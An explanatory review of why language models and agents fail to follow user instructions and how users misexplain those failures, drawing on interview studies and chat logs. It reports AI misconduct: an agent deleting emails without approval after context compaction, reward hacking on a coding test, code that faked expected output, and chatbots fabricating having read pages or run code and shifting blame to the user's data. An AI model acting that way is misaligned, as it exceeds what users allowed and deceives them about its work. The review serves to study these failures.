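# How users explain a language model's failure to follow instructions, and what helps them judge it correctly

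## Why language models fail to follow instructions, and two ways users explain it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, using statistical patterns from a very large body of writing. A chatbot such as ChatGPT lets people exchange messages with a language model. An agent is a language model that also uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as editing files or sending email. People instruct both in ordinary language. An instruction failure occurs when the output or action departs from the user's request or breaks a rule the user set. How the user explains the failure shapes what they do next.

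Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a long report in no more than 400 words, in plain paragraphs. The reply runs to 460 words and ends with a bulleted list. The user complains, the chatbot apologises, and the second attempt has no bullets but is still 430 words long. The user might decide that "no more than" was the wrong phrase and look for one that works, or that the software has a bug. The user might also think that the chatbot read the request carelessly, that it understood the request but judged that the report deserved more space, or that it cannot count.

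### Program or person

Each of these guesses comes from a mental model, a person's working idea of how a system operates, used to predict and explain what it does. People build mental models quickly and from little evidence. The design researcher Norman (1988), in *The Psychopathology of Everyday Things*, wrote of the human mind, "Give it the slightest clue and off it goes". Norman also observed that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people confuse similar devices, and that they keep superstitious habits that take little effort.

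Users commonly think of chatbots and agents in two ways. The program-like view is that a language model executes instructions as ordinary software does, the same way every time. The person-like view is that it understands, intends, remembers and disobeys as a person does. One user can hold both views and may switch between them within a conversation.

The person-like view has a long history in research on computers. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people were polite to a computer, returned its favours and applied gender stereotypes to it. Nass and Moon attributed this to habit and argued that anthropomorphism could not explain the results. So typing "please" to a chatbot doesn't show that a user believes someone is there. The habit may also fade as a technology ages. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*,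 repeated the original study behind CASA ("computers are social actors") and found that participants no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. According to *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, the effect should still hold for chatbots, because they are new and give stronger social cues. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, adds that people are especially prone to infer a mind behind linguistic behaviour.

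Treating a machine as if it had a mind can help people predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the "intentional stance". The observer assumes that a thing is a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. This works well for someone playing against a chess computer. Dennett contrasted it with the design stance, in which the observer predicts from how the thing was built, including its program. A user can judge either stance by how accurate its predictions are. The harm comes from misattribution, which means blaming an instruction failure on something that didn't cause it.

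The psychologist Bernard Weiner's scheme for how people explain success and failure helps show where the two views go wrong. Weiner classified causes by whether they lie inside or outside the actor, whether they last, and whether someone could have controlled them. People blame a student who fails an exam through laziness, because the cause is internal and controllable, but they sympathize with a student who fails because the exam was unfair. What they expect to happen on the next exam depends on whether the cause lasts.

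Users who see a chatbot as person-like think the cause of a broken word limit is inside the chatbot and under its control, so a reprimand seems sensible. Users who see it as program-like blame a badly worded command or a bug that lasts until somebody changes something, so they expect a wording that works once to keep working. Either mistake upsets calibration, the match between how much a user trusts a system and how reliable it is on the task. A user may stop counting words after three summaries of the right length. This is over-reliance, which means accepting an output or action that the user should have checked or rejected. A user who concludes that the chatbot is wilful may stop using it for work it does well.

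### How an instruction reaches the model

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates the model from the product around it. Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and conversation does not change them. When a user sends a message, the product assembles a single text. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) writes the accumulated history as a list, [s, u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …], where s is the system prompt, each u is a user message and each a is a reply. The system prompt contains instructions from the company that deploys the model and is usually hidden from the user. The product adds the new request to the end of the list, along with any documents it has retrieved. An instruction such as "No more than 400 words" makes up only a few words of the resulting text.

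The list has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account when it produces output. If a session grows too long, many products automatically replace the earlier text with a summary, a step called context compaction.

From the assembled text the model computes a score y for every possible next token, a token being a word or part of one. The product turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. This is sampling. The usual formula for the probability of token i is

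pᵢ = exp(yᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

where T, the temperature, sets how adventurous the choice is. Take two candidates whose scores differ by 1. At T = 1 the better one has a 73% chance, and at T = 0.5 it has 88%. As T approaches 0 the better one wins every time. The chosen token joins the text and the calculation starts again. In an agent, some of the output is a command to a tool, and the tool's result goes back into the context as more text.

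Nothing in this loop compares the length of the reply with 400, unless someone has added ordinary software that counts.

### Where it goes wrong

Some instructions have two reasonable readings. A limit of 400 words may or may not cover the title, and "plain paragraphs" may or may not rule out a numbered conclusion. A reply can satisfy one reading and break the other, and a user who had only the second in mind will think the model disobeyed. The cause is the wording rather than the model, and the user can fix it. The program-like view works fairly well here because it leads users to recheck their wording.

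A language model follows a user's instruction less reliably when it conflicts with another that the user cannot see. For example, the system prompt may ask for bulleted key points at the end of every summary, while the user asks for a summary without them. The reply can meet only one of these requests. If the model follows the system prompt, it appears to the user to have ignored a clear instruction.

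Hidden text can change a model's results even when it is irrelevant to the task. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions whose answers did not depend on the date, varying only the date in the system prompt across all of 2024. Accuracy differed between a model's best and worst dates by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics problems. No date was reliably good. These gaps overstate the everyday effect because they compare the best and worst days of a year, and the tests measured whether models answered correctly rather than whether they followed instructions. Still, six rewordings of the system prompt changed accuracy about as much as the dates did on the one model where the paper compared them.

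Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for a week in December 2025, letting the company's servers insert the date. Scores varied by up to 4 points over the week, but two runs on the same date always gave identical scores. A user who reran a request later the same day would have seen the same behaviour, but might have seen different behaviour the next day without having changed the prompt.

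In a long session, the instruction may no longer be in the model's context. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied side constraints, which are instructions that change which ways of doing a task are acceptable without changing the task itself. Prompted by a report of an agent that deleted a user's email, they asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to suggest emails to delete from an inbox and not to act until told. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a scripted message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions.

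The summary omitted the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions. Deletions occurred in 28 of those 75, compared with 2 of the 25 sessions in which the summary kept the rule. So the missing rule accounts for most of the failures, though the agent usually did no harm without it. When the researchers restated the rule after compaction, 13 of 100 sessions still ended in deletions, so having an instruction in the context makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

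How often compaction drops a rule depends heavily on the setting. Wang and colleagues found that only 17% of rules survived on average, but they had planted most of the rules in long conversations, many assembled from unrelated pieces, and used mostly smaller open models to write the summaries. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions, where the next summary kept 81% of 269 user constraints. Summaries dropped only 6.2% of the statements about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

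One reason, Salle and colleagues suggest, is that an agent can recover the purpose of a project by rereading its files, whereas "don't touch the login page" exists only in the conversation unless someone has copied it into a rules file, a text file of standing instructions that a coding agent reads. In a separate set of benchmark tests, they explicitly asked for the summaries to include constraints that should persist, but rules still disappeared. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that an agent is unlikely to search for lost text when nothing tells it which parts are gone. The work continues smoothly, so the user gets no signal either. Saying "it forgot" is close to right, but a hint can often remind a person of a forgotten rule, whereas here the user has to supply the text again.

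Because of random sampling, a model can break a rule even when the prompt states it clearly and nothing conflicts with it. *LLMbench* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing model outputs, shows repeated runs of one prompt on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. Three of the replies had 442, 409 and 368 words. Under a 400-word limit, two would fail and one would pass, although stating the limit in the prompt would presumably have shortened all three. The tool also makes small edits to a prompt. With "please" added, the reply had 458 words, and with a full stop added, it had 383. Repeating the prompt unchanged varied the length nearly as much. A user who tried either edit and got a compliant reply might still credit the edit, and so form what Norman calls a superstitious habit.

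Setting the temperature to 0 often does not remove the variation, although *LLMbench* describes that setting as deterministic. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight tasks at temperature 0. Accuracy differed by as much as 15 percentage points between runs of the same test. On college mathematics, GPT-4o gave the same final answer in all ten runs for half of the questions, but did not repeat its wording across all ten runs for any question. When Atil and colleagues ran a small model on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, its output was identical each time. They suspect that the variation comes from the methods hosting companies use to serve many requests quickly.

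Later measurements also show outputs varying at temperature 0, with exceptions. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs at temperature 0 for GPT-4o mini and 9% for a small Llama model. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that an agent built on Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of its tasks over ten identical runs at temperature 0. The GPT-5.1 scores mentioned earlier did repeat exactly on a given date, but they came from multiple-choice tests with reasoning switched off, and Atil and colleagues had found that shorter outputs vary less.

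*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) helps to explain why some outputs change between runs and others don't. Small numerical differences between runs barely affect tokens whose probability is near 0 or 1, but matter a good deal for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model should therefore be fairly consistent in following a rule it keeps by a wide margin, but will follow a borderline rule in some runs and break it in others. Users can rarely do much about the temperature setting, and *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, notes that some reasoning models do not accept temperature 0.

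But most users don't need identical wording. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that differences between runs matter only when they affect the properties a process depends on. If a process only needs summaries under 400 words, for example, ten different summaries would be fine as long as all ten met that limit.

Sometimes a model cannot do what an instruction asks, or cannot do it reliably. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the answer, are one example. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) paired 300 questions with simple rules, such as a word limit, a particular language or capital letters only, and applied each rule once to the answer and once to the reasoning. Six open models complied in 57.3% of answers and 15.6% of reasoning texts. *ReasonIF* set the word limit at a length that a model would stay under about 20% of the time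 with no instruction, so a score near 20% means the limit had no effect. No model ever followed the capital-letters rule in its reasoning.

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was told to reason about 10 + 5 in fewer than five words. It began its reasoning with a sentence about the limit that was itself too long, then gave the correct answer, 15. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, found that none of 13 models complied more than 15.4% of the time. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Users who explain the model as they would a person would call this defiance. A weakness shared by so many models looks more like a missing skill, and Kwon and colleagues could partly teach it, raising one model's score from 0.11 to 0.27 with extra training. Users have little control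 over this kind of cause, which is in the developer's hands.

Having a model think harder, as one might ask a careless colleague to do, does not always help. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that explicit reasoning can make them worse at following instructions.

An agent can also follow the instruction and get the facts wrong. If a tool returns only the first ten pages of the report, the summary will leave out the conclusions the user asked for. An error message that resembles a success message causes a similar problem. In both cases the fault is in the tool's output, not in the wording of the instruction or the sampling, and the user will find it sooner in the log of actions than in the reply.

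The last cause is training that rewards apparent success. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by rewarding, for instance, answers that human raters prefer or code that passes tests. If a forbidden shortcut earns the same reward as honest work, training can strengthen the shortcut. Researchers call the resulting behaviour reward hacking. Salle and colleagues saw it on ProgramBench, a test in which agents must rebuild a program without copying the original or using the internet. Reward hacking began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context, so lost instructions cannot explain how it started. The experiment does not trace the behaviour to particular rewards in training.

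Here the person-like view comes closest to a good prediction, since it is useful to expect that the model "will cheat if it can". But the view leads users to the wrong remedy, because scolding the model adds a few words to one session's context and doesn't change the weights.

### Telling the causes apart

The same symptom can have any of these causes, so the reply alone is seldom enough to identify the cause. Lin recommends judging the whole configuration, including prompts, sampling settings, tools and stored memory, and changing parts of it to see what happens. Users can do this themselves on a small scale.

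One clean rerun is weak evidence that a model follows a rule reliably. Even if it breaks the rule in 30% of runs, it will follow it five times in a row about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). A fresh session restores a dropped rule but also removes earlier messages that may have conflicted with it. To find out which change mattered, a user must add the old messages back one at a time. The same sampling process produces both the failure and the chatbot's explanation of it, so the explanation cannot replace a log.

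| Cause | What the program-like view infers | What the person-like view infers | A test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | The user typed the wrong command | It misunderstood, or was being awkward | Spell out one reading, with an example, and run it again |
| Conflict with another instruction | A bug overrides the request | It prefers its own way | Remove the other visible rules; try the request in a product with a different system prompt |
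| Instruction dropped from context | The rule still applies, so something else broke | It forgot, or stopped caring | Restate the rule in a fresh session; look for it in the summary, if the product shows one |
| Sampling variation | The latest edit to the prompt fixed or broke it | It was careless this time | Rerun the unchanged prompt at least five times |
| Missing ability | Nobody has found the right command yet | It is not trying | Set the rule alone, on an easy task, and see whether every run fails |
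| Mistaken reading of a file or tool | The software corrupted the data | It lied about reading the file | Read the action log and compare what the tool returned with the original |
| Training that rewards apparent success | The tests pass, so the work is done | It cheated, and a reprimand will stop it | Read the action log for forbidden steps; check the result with a test the agent never saw |

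## Interview studies: what people think happened when a chatbot ignored them

After one or two replies, most people form an opinion about why a chatbot ignored their instruction, and they act on it. Few rerun the same prompt five times or remove earlier messages one by one to see which mattered. Researchers have studied these opinions by interviewing users and, in some studies, also watching them write instructions.

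### Briefing a chatbot like a colleague

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) asked ten people with no background in writing prompts to improve a chatbot that was supposed to talk an amateur cook through a recipe as a professional chef would. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. The participants used a design tool that let them edit the instructions, chat with the result and test their changes systematically.

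Participants seldom tested anything systematically. When they noticed a curt or unhelpful reply, they added a sentence asking for something better and tried again. After one good reply the problem seemed solved, but after a bad one they tended to decide that the model couldn't do that sort of thing. They also preferred to describe the behaviour they wanted and made little use of sample conversations, although GPT-3 often imitated samples better than it followed descriptions. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues attributed these habits to people's experience of instructing other people and to a tendency to generalise too far from what they had just seen.

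When a colleague has understood a clear request and still hasn't carried it out, it is reasonable to think that they can't or won't. Users who reasoned the same way about GPT-3 blamed the model's limits when a different prompt might have worked. Because outputs are sampled, a model can also fail once at something it usually does, so a user who stops at the first failure may wrongly conclude that the model can't do it.

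Ten people using one model cannot show how common this reasoning is, and part of the finding is now out of date. Plain descriptions often steered GPT-3 poorly, but they work much better with current models, which developers have trained far more heavily to follow instructions. Models of that period were also very sensitive to the form of a prompt. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) reviews work by Sclar and colleagues (2024), which found that small changes in wording and formatting could move accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on some benchmarks.

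Users' understanding of what these systems can do has not kept pace with the systems themselves. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 31 people thought aloud while attempting tasks with two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. They generally succeeded, though the researchers had designed the tasks to be simple and doable. The study still found five usability problems, the first being a mismatch between the agents' abilities and the participants' mental models. Another was that the agents presumed trust without having established their credibility. Participants could therefore succeed at a simple task without knowing what to expect from a harder one.

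### The chatbot as a search engine

People who think of a chatbot as a search engine make different mistakes. In *Building Appropriate Mental Models*, Brachman and colleagues (2025) studied 24 employees of a large international technology company who used an agentic chatbot to find information by asking for it in ordinary language. According to *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind*, a blog post about the study, 17 of the 24 talked about search capabilities and only 9 mentioned concepts such as large language models. Most participants based their understanding on systems they already knew.

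ChatGPT users had described this imagined search engine in more detail two years earlier. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an interview study about privacy, asked 19 people how chatbots handle what users type. Eight pictured a live keyword search of the internet or a database drawn from it, followed by a step that combined the results. One thought that fixed rules matched keywords to databases, and another assumed that human workers were involved in the replies. Four more could explain almost nothing about the process, and one of them called it a kind of magic. Six, all with technical backgrounds, described a single trained model that produces one word after another.

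People without that background probably expect rules and databases because they are used to software that works that way. A library catalogue or a flight-booking site, like a chatbot, starts with an empty box, but it applies fixed rules to a query and returns stored records. The belief also seems to have lasted. *January AI Reality Check* (2026), a brief from the American trade association SMACNA, cites a survey in which 45% of respondents thought a chatbot looks up its answer in a database. The brief doesn't identify the survey, so the figure is only a rough sign.

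Treating a chatbot as a lookup tool is a version of the program-like view, and it shapes how users explain a failure. In a lookup, a bad result means that the right record is missing or the keywords were wrong. So a user whose 400-word summary came back too long has reason to try other keywords, but little reason to rerun the same request or suspect a conflicting instruction. SMACNA warns that this view also leads people to assume the chatbot has picked the right answer from a list and to think a short prompt is good enough. Short prompts leave out the details that would clarify an ambiguous instruction.

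The search view is also partly true, which makes it harder to correct. Brachman's participants used a system that did search. Their error would be to treat its reply as a record it had found, when a model had written the reply and could misstate or ignore the search results. Many judged answers by simple signs such as length, not by the credibility of the sources, and they were highly confident in some wrong answers.

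Their questions fit the search view closely. They asked how the chatbot identified and ranked its sources, and they needed help to see how each source had influenced the reply. A list that separates the sources the system checked from those it used would answer part of this. Sixteen of the 24 wanted more detail about the system's logic and reasoning, but only 11 of those 16 opened the written explanation on offer.

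Users also have to guess whether the system learns from them. One participant in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* believed that ChatGPT had a personal version of its model for each user, because its answers had improved markedly within a conversation. The growing context alone can explain that improvement. If she were right, a correction made on Monday would still apply in a new conversation on Tuesday. In fact, it will apply only if the product has a memory feature that stores the correction and puts it back into the context. Without one, a user who expects the correction to carry over will think the chatbot has started to ignore a rule it had learned.

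### Switching between tool and person

These studies sort people by what they believe at one moment, but interviews with experienced users suggest that many hold several beliefs and move between them. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American research university, 35 of whom used language models. In the interviews, 28 of the 36 students described the model as an instrument and 25 described it in human terms. The researchers judged that 20 switched between the two.

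One student said they couldn't trust the chatbot because "it's just a mathematical framework that gives me words based on probabilities", but also called it "he", thanked it and felt bad about being rude to it. Another student, exasperated by repeated errors in code, told the model to please stop, then said in the interview that it isn't human and has no consciousness.

Viana and colleagues argue that switching between an instrumental and a human view of the model is adaptive. They say the instrumental view keeps users' expectations in line with what the tool can do, and the human view makes constantly correcting it easier to bear. They also warn designers that an interface that forces users to see the model only as a machine, or only as an agent, might take away something that helps them cope.

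The interviews support the first half of that argument better than the second. The student who thanked the chatbot held two views in an orderly way, knowing that thanks did not improve the answers, so the courtesy did not lead to a wrong prediction or a misattribution. The outburst over the code looks more like ordinary frustration than a technique, and the study did not measure whether students who switched were better at spotting errors. The count of 20 also depends on interpretation, since the two coders settled their readings by discussion and did not report how often they had agreed independently.

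Viana and colleagues see a drawback in treating a system as a social actor. Users can forgive its failures as missteps anyone might make, and may then learn little from them about how often to expect more. The researchers suggest that this forgiveness, combined with the effort users have already invested and models' habit of agreeing with them, may deepen over-reliance.

The tool-like descriptions differ in accuracy too. A student who wrote academic English with ChatGPT's help defended the practice to a sceptical committee by comparing it to using a calculator or statistical software. The comparison worked as an argument about legitimate assistance, but it is a poor guide to how ChatGPT behaves, because a calculator gives the same answer to the same sum every time. "Words based on probabilities" is also a tool-like description, but it leads a user to expect variation.

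Sometimes the person-like description is the more useful one. A doctoral student who used ChatGPT for statistical programming had a graph that stayed the same whatever data went in. The code contained a function that simply generated the expected output, which the student described as "what it knew I wanted to like see". This phrase describes a failure that looks like success, which training for apparent success can produce, and gives users a reason to check the code behind a pleasing result, even though it credits the model with a motive if taken literally. The student went back to documentation and online forums, and used the model only as a last resort.

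Switching between views of a chatbot can work when users treat it as a person only in how politely they speak to it, and rely on a reasonably accurate view of it to decide what to check. Users get confused when they also choose a remedy as if the chatbot were a person.

### What users do next

The most common remedy in these interviews was to reword the request. Viana and colleagues found that 32 of the 36 students refined their prompts over several attempts, 31 checked answers outside the model, and 12 compared one model with another. The student who thanked the chatbot had once asked it for a recipe using only the ingredients in the kitchen, and it suggested extra groceries three times. The student began to write more specific prompts, was "even rude" at times, and came to feel good at asking. Because the student had become both more specific and ruder, they could not tell which change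 had worked, or whether sending the same request a fourth time would have worked as well.

Twenty-two students stopped using a model for particular tasks but kept using it for others. One stopped asking for research papers after the model repeatedly invented them, realizing that sorting out the fakes would take as long as an ordinary search. The doctoral student with the faulty graph had earlier spent two hours prompting for help with a data problem, then learned how to solve it in thirty minutes from documentation and videos. Unlike the GPT-3 participants, this student looked for the fault in the instruction, and blamed the failed prompting on not understanding the problem well enough to describe it. Giving up was a sound decision in both cases because it followed repeated failures on one kind of task.

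Retries look rare when researchers count messages instead of people. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people online to chat with one of 20 models, ranging from small open ones to leading models of early 2026 such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Each participant spent up to ten minutes on each of two tasks they chose themselves. While chatting, participants wrote 10,174 private notes on why they sent messages and how they reacted to the replies. They retried or revised an earlier request in only 2.9% of their messages, or about one in 26 if opening requests, which cannot be retries, are excluded. They asked for a variation in another 2.3% of messages and extended or built on the task in about 57%.

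Jin and colleagues take this to suggest that users rarely need to rephrase. That may be largely right for everyday tasks with recent models, although the GPT-3 participants struggled much more. It is also consistent with the figure of 32 students in 36, which would include a person who rephrases once a month. But the private notes suggest that the count misses some failures. One participant, an inexperienced traveller, asked for help preparing for a trip and got a standard checklist. In a note, the participant complained that the reply was generic and overlooked the conference the trip was for. The participant's next message mentioned none of this and asked for a structured breakdown, so someone reading only the conversation would think the task was going well.

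Leading models had difficulty inferring the notes from the conversation, and giving a model the notes improved its predictions of what the user would do next by 41.7% in relative terms. Chat logs without such notes, including those in which users ask for abilities a system lacks, therefore omit part of what users were thinking. Even in the notes, users usually explain their next message with a goal or a preference, such as wanting a different style or more relevant content, which doesn't show what they believed had gone wrong.

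Some users repeat an ignored instruction, which can work even without added emphasis. For example, if compaction has dropped a rule, restating it puts the missing text back. Leviathan and colleagues (2025) also found that including a question twice in one prompt improves the accuracy of models that don't reason step by step. A user who repeats an instruction in capital letters and gets a better reply may therefore credit the capitals even if the repetition made the difference.

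### Politeness, insults and threats

People also change their tone. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes a downward spiral that its researchers noticed in their own use of chatbots, in which impolite prompts got less useful replies and a user might then become ruder still. They set up a study across several languages to examine it. In ordinary use, rude messages also tend to be short, vague and late in a conversation that has already gone wrong, so rudeness may not have caused the worse replies. Blaming it seems natural because a person who is insulted may well stop cooperating. Controlled tests isolate the effect of tone by holding the task constant and changing only the words around it.

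Early results conflict. Yin and colleagues (2024) found that impolite prompts often led to poor performance, though extreme politeness did not guarantee better performance. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) found the reverse. They rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and gave them to GPT-4o, which answered 80.8% correctly when the prompts were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude, a difference of two questions out of 50. Drawing on other work from 2025, including a report by Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School, Kumar and Dobariya concluded that the effects of tone are real but inconsistent across models and tasks.

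The same two researchers then ran a much larger test. They took 570 questions from MMLU, a standard examination for language models with questions on 57 subjects, and placed one of seven openings before each. The flattering one praised the system's "infinite wisdom". The threatening one told the model that a wrong answer would get its environment "wiped and permanently terminated". None offered a reward. Each of four models answered every version ten times, with these average scores:

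| Tone of the opening | GPT-4o | GPT-5 nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 88.6% | 86.3% | 89.2% | 86.8% |
| Very polite | 88.5% | 86.3% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| Polite | 88.7% | 86.2% | 89.0% | 87.7% |
| Neutral | 87.8% | 86.4% | 90.1% | 88.3% |
| Rude | 89.0% | 86.8% | 87.7% | 85.3% |
| Very rude | 88.2% | 87.0% | 87.7% | 86.0% |
| Threatening | 88.7% | 86.9% | 88.6% | 87.0% |

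Very rude prompts lost their advantage on GPT-4o, scoring slightly below very polite ones. Compared with the neutral opening, the threat raised scores by less than one percentage point on each OpenAI model and lowered them by one to two points on each Google model, so it brought no overall gain across the four.

Even these small differences may have little to do with tone. The largest gap for any model, three percentage points on Flash Lite, is 17 questions out of 570. Repeating the test ten times did not make that figure more reliable, because Flash Lite gave identical results every time. Kumar and Dobariya also used only one wording for each tone, so some other quirk of the wording could explain the whole effect.

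Tone had a larger effect on length. Flash Lite wrote 1,222 tokens on average after the neutral opening and 2,195 after the polite one, so the polite version's output would cost about 80% more for a customer who pays by the token. GPT-4o's replies were shortest after the rude opening, at 223 tokens, and longest after the flattering one, at 291. One explanation Kumar and Dobariya mention is that training on human preferences and conversation leads models to associate courtesy with a certain style of reply. If so, "please" can lead to longer or more careful answers without the model feeling flattered or offended.

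The openings also differed in what they asked for. The rude one asked for no "extra text", the very rude one asked for no "useless commentary", and the neutral one asked for a single letter. The polite one asked the model to read the question carefully. These requests probably explain some of the difference in length, since politely asking for a single letter might shorten a reply just as much.

None of those requests for brevity produced a short reply. All four models also had a system prompt instructing them to show their reasoning step by step, and their average replies ran to hundreds of tokens or more. Flash Lite wrote 1,652 tokens after the rude opening, which forbade extra text, and that was over 400 more than after the neutral one. A user who saw only the opening and the reply would think the model had ignored a blunt order, and might well try a blunter one. Removing the conflicting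 line from the system prompt would be a more promising fix, but in most products only the company that deploys the model can do that.

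## Chat logs: asking for abilities the system does not have

Some instructions fail however the user words them, because the product cannot carry them out. For example, a chatbot without a web connection cannot read a linked page. Chat logs contain real requests of this kind, and researchers can identify them if they know exactly what the chatbot could do.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat*, a collection of over a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, by offering the public free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record what they typed. O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched its programming conversations for signs that users thought the chatbot had abilities it lacked.

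With most products, an outsider could not be sure which abilities were switched on. In 2023, for example, OpenAI offered a tool for running Python code only to paying subscribers who opted in, and later made it standard. The abilities of the WildChat chatbot are known. It was a web page that passed messages to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the researchers could see that those calls included no extra tools. It could not search the web, accept files, run code or return anything but text, so whenever it claimed to have visited a website or run a program, the claim was false. It also had no user accounts, so nothing carried over from one conversation to the next.

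### What users asked for

O'Brien and colleagues started with 11,429 English conversations that contained Python code. One language model, told to include doubtful cases, flagged possible examples of eight misconceptions. A second model shortened the list, a third applied detailed definitions, and at least one researcher then read every remaining conversation. After the researchers removed duplicates and text in other languages, 754 conversations remained, and 450 of them contained at least one likely misconception.

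The 60% figure covers only the 754 conversations that the models had selected as suspicious. Across all 11,429 conversations, the rate is about 4%, which is a minimum because the filter will have missed some. In an earlier random sample of 500, at least two coders agreed on a likely misconception in 50, or 10%, but they used looser definitions and three extra categories that the researchers later dropped as too hard to judge.

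| What the user seemed to expect | Conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 221 | "look at this website, it shows how to create lag in mlforecast" |
| Working out sums as a calculator does | 85 | "compute the integral of x^(-1/3) from 0 to 27" |
| Running code | 84 | "can you run the above code and test if it works" |
| Producing images, sound or other non-text output | 62 | "draw a picture for function gauss(0,1)" |
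| Remembering earlier conversations | 8 | A request to repeat a message the user had sent in an earlier session |
| Acting on the user's own computer | 7 | "copy the code to my clipboard" |
| Knowing the latest software versions | 6 | A request to update code for the newest version of OpenAI's interface |
| Clearing the conversation on command | 5 | The single word "clear" |

A few conversations contained more than one misconception. A language model often gets sums right, but it does so by predicting text, so a correct answer to 9 + 10 doesn't show how well it will do on 56⁷⁹ × 9206, which one user also asked for.

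Both of the views that users take of chatbots appear in the rarer requests. In five cases, a user typed "clear", as if the chatbot were a command line, and the chatbot never explained that no such command existed. Another user opened with "i have code that you and i were working on earlier", pasted in a script and grew impatient, as one might with a forgetful colleague, when the chatbot's reply didn't reflect that earlier work.

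### Five kinds of reply

The clearest reply was a refusal, such as a statement that the chatbot could not browse the internet. O'Brien and colleagues found refusals in 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%), but they searched for phrases like "I cannot", so they will have missed refusals worded differently. Refusals could also mislead users about the reason for them. In one conversation, the chatbot was unable to extract data from a website but refused on the grounds that this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies. A user who believed that would think the chatbot was able to extract the data.

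The researchers describe four other kinds of reply but don't give an overall rate for any of them. In some, the model complied but added a caveat. For example, three of the six users who wanted the latest version of some software got a note about when the model's training data ended, followed by code. The other three got no warning.

The chatbot also steered users to a different task, usually by offering a program instead of a result. In 44 of the 85 conversations about sums, the chatbot introduced Python. Some users accepted the program and others objected. One user asked for graphs of stock prices in five successive messages, and in the fifth suggested that the chatbot take screenshots of its Python results.

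In fabricated compliance, the chatbot claims to have done something it did not or could not do. When asked to look at a documentation page, the chatbot listed "key points from the linked website" that described a different method from the one on the page. When asked to test some code if it could, it claimed to have tried the code on another website. When a user asked for a reminder to make a phone call in two days, it confirmed one for 2pm, a time the user had never mentioned. Another user asked which of eleven numbers added up to 389. The chatbot wrote a program to find out and displayed two sets of numbers as its supposed output. Both sets added up to 389, but they included a 6 and a 14 that were not on the user's list.

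Lastly, the chatbot often attempted the task without mentioning any limits. For a few lines of beginner's Python, its answer was probably right, so the user had no reason to doubt that the code had run. It got harder questions wrong in the same confident tone. In what looked like a homework problem, it calculated the Earth's effective temperature as about 0.6 kelvin, close to absolute zero, and the user moved on to the next question.

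### Why the wrong belief survives

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user has a chance to learn which ability it lacks. Some users in the logs responded by pasting in the text they had wanted the chatbot to fetch, which solved the problem. If the chatbot fabricates a result instead, the user loses that chance and gets false evidence that the chatbot has the ability. When the chatbot appears to have read the documentation but its code fails, the user will look for another cause, such as outdated documentation, a bad installation or a badly worded request. These guesses are reasonable, but they blame the wrong thing if the chatbot never saw the page.

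In one conversation, a user linked to a weather dataset on Kaggle, a site for sharing data, and asked for a program to read it. The chatbot guessed that the file had columns named Month, Day and Hour, but it had a single column for date and time. When the program stopped with an error, the chatbot advised the user to check that the dataset had loaded correctly and that the columns existed. The chatbot had not claimed outright to have opened the file, but its advice shifted the blame from its own guess to the data.

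Users who found the real cause of a failure sometimes still believed the chatbot had abilities it lacked. One user struggled with code for a messaging library and worked out that the chatbot had used an outdated version. The user then gave it a link to the official documentation, which the chatbot couldn't read.

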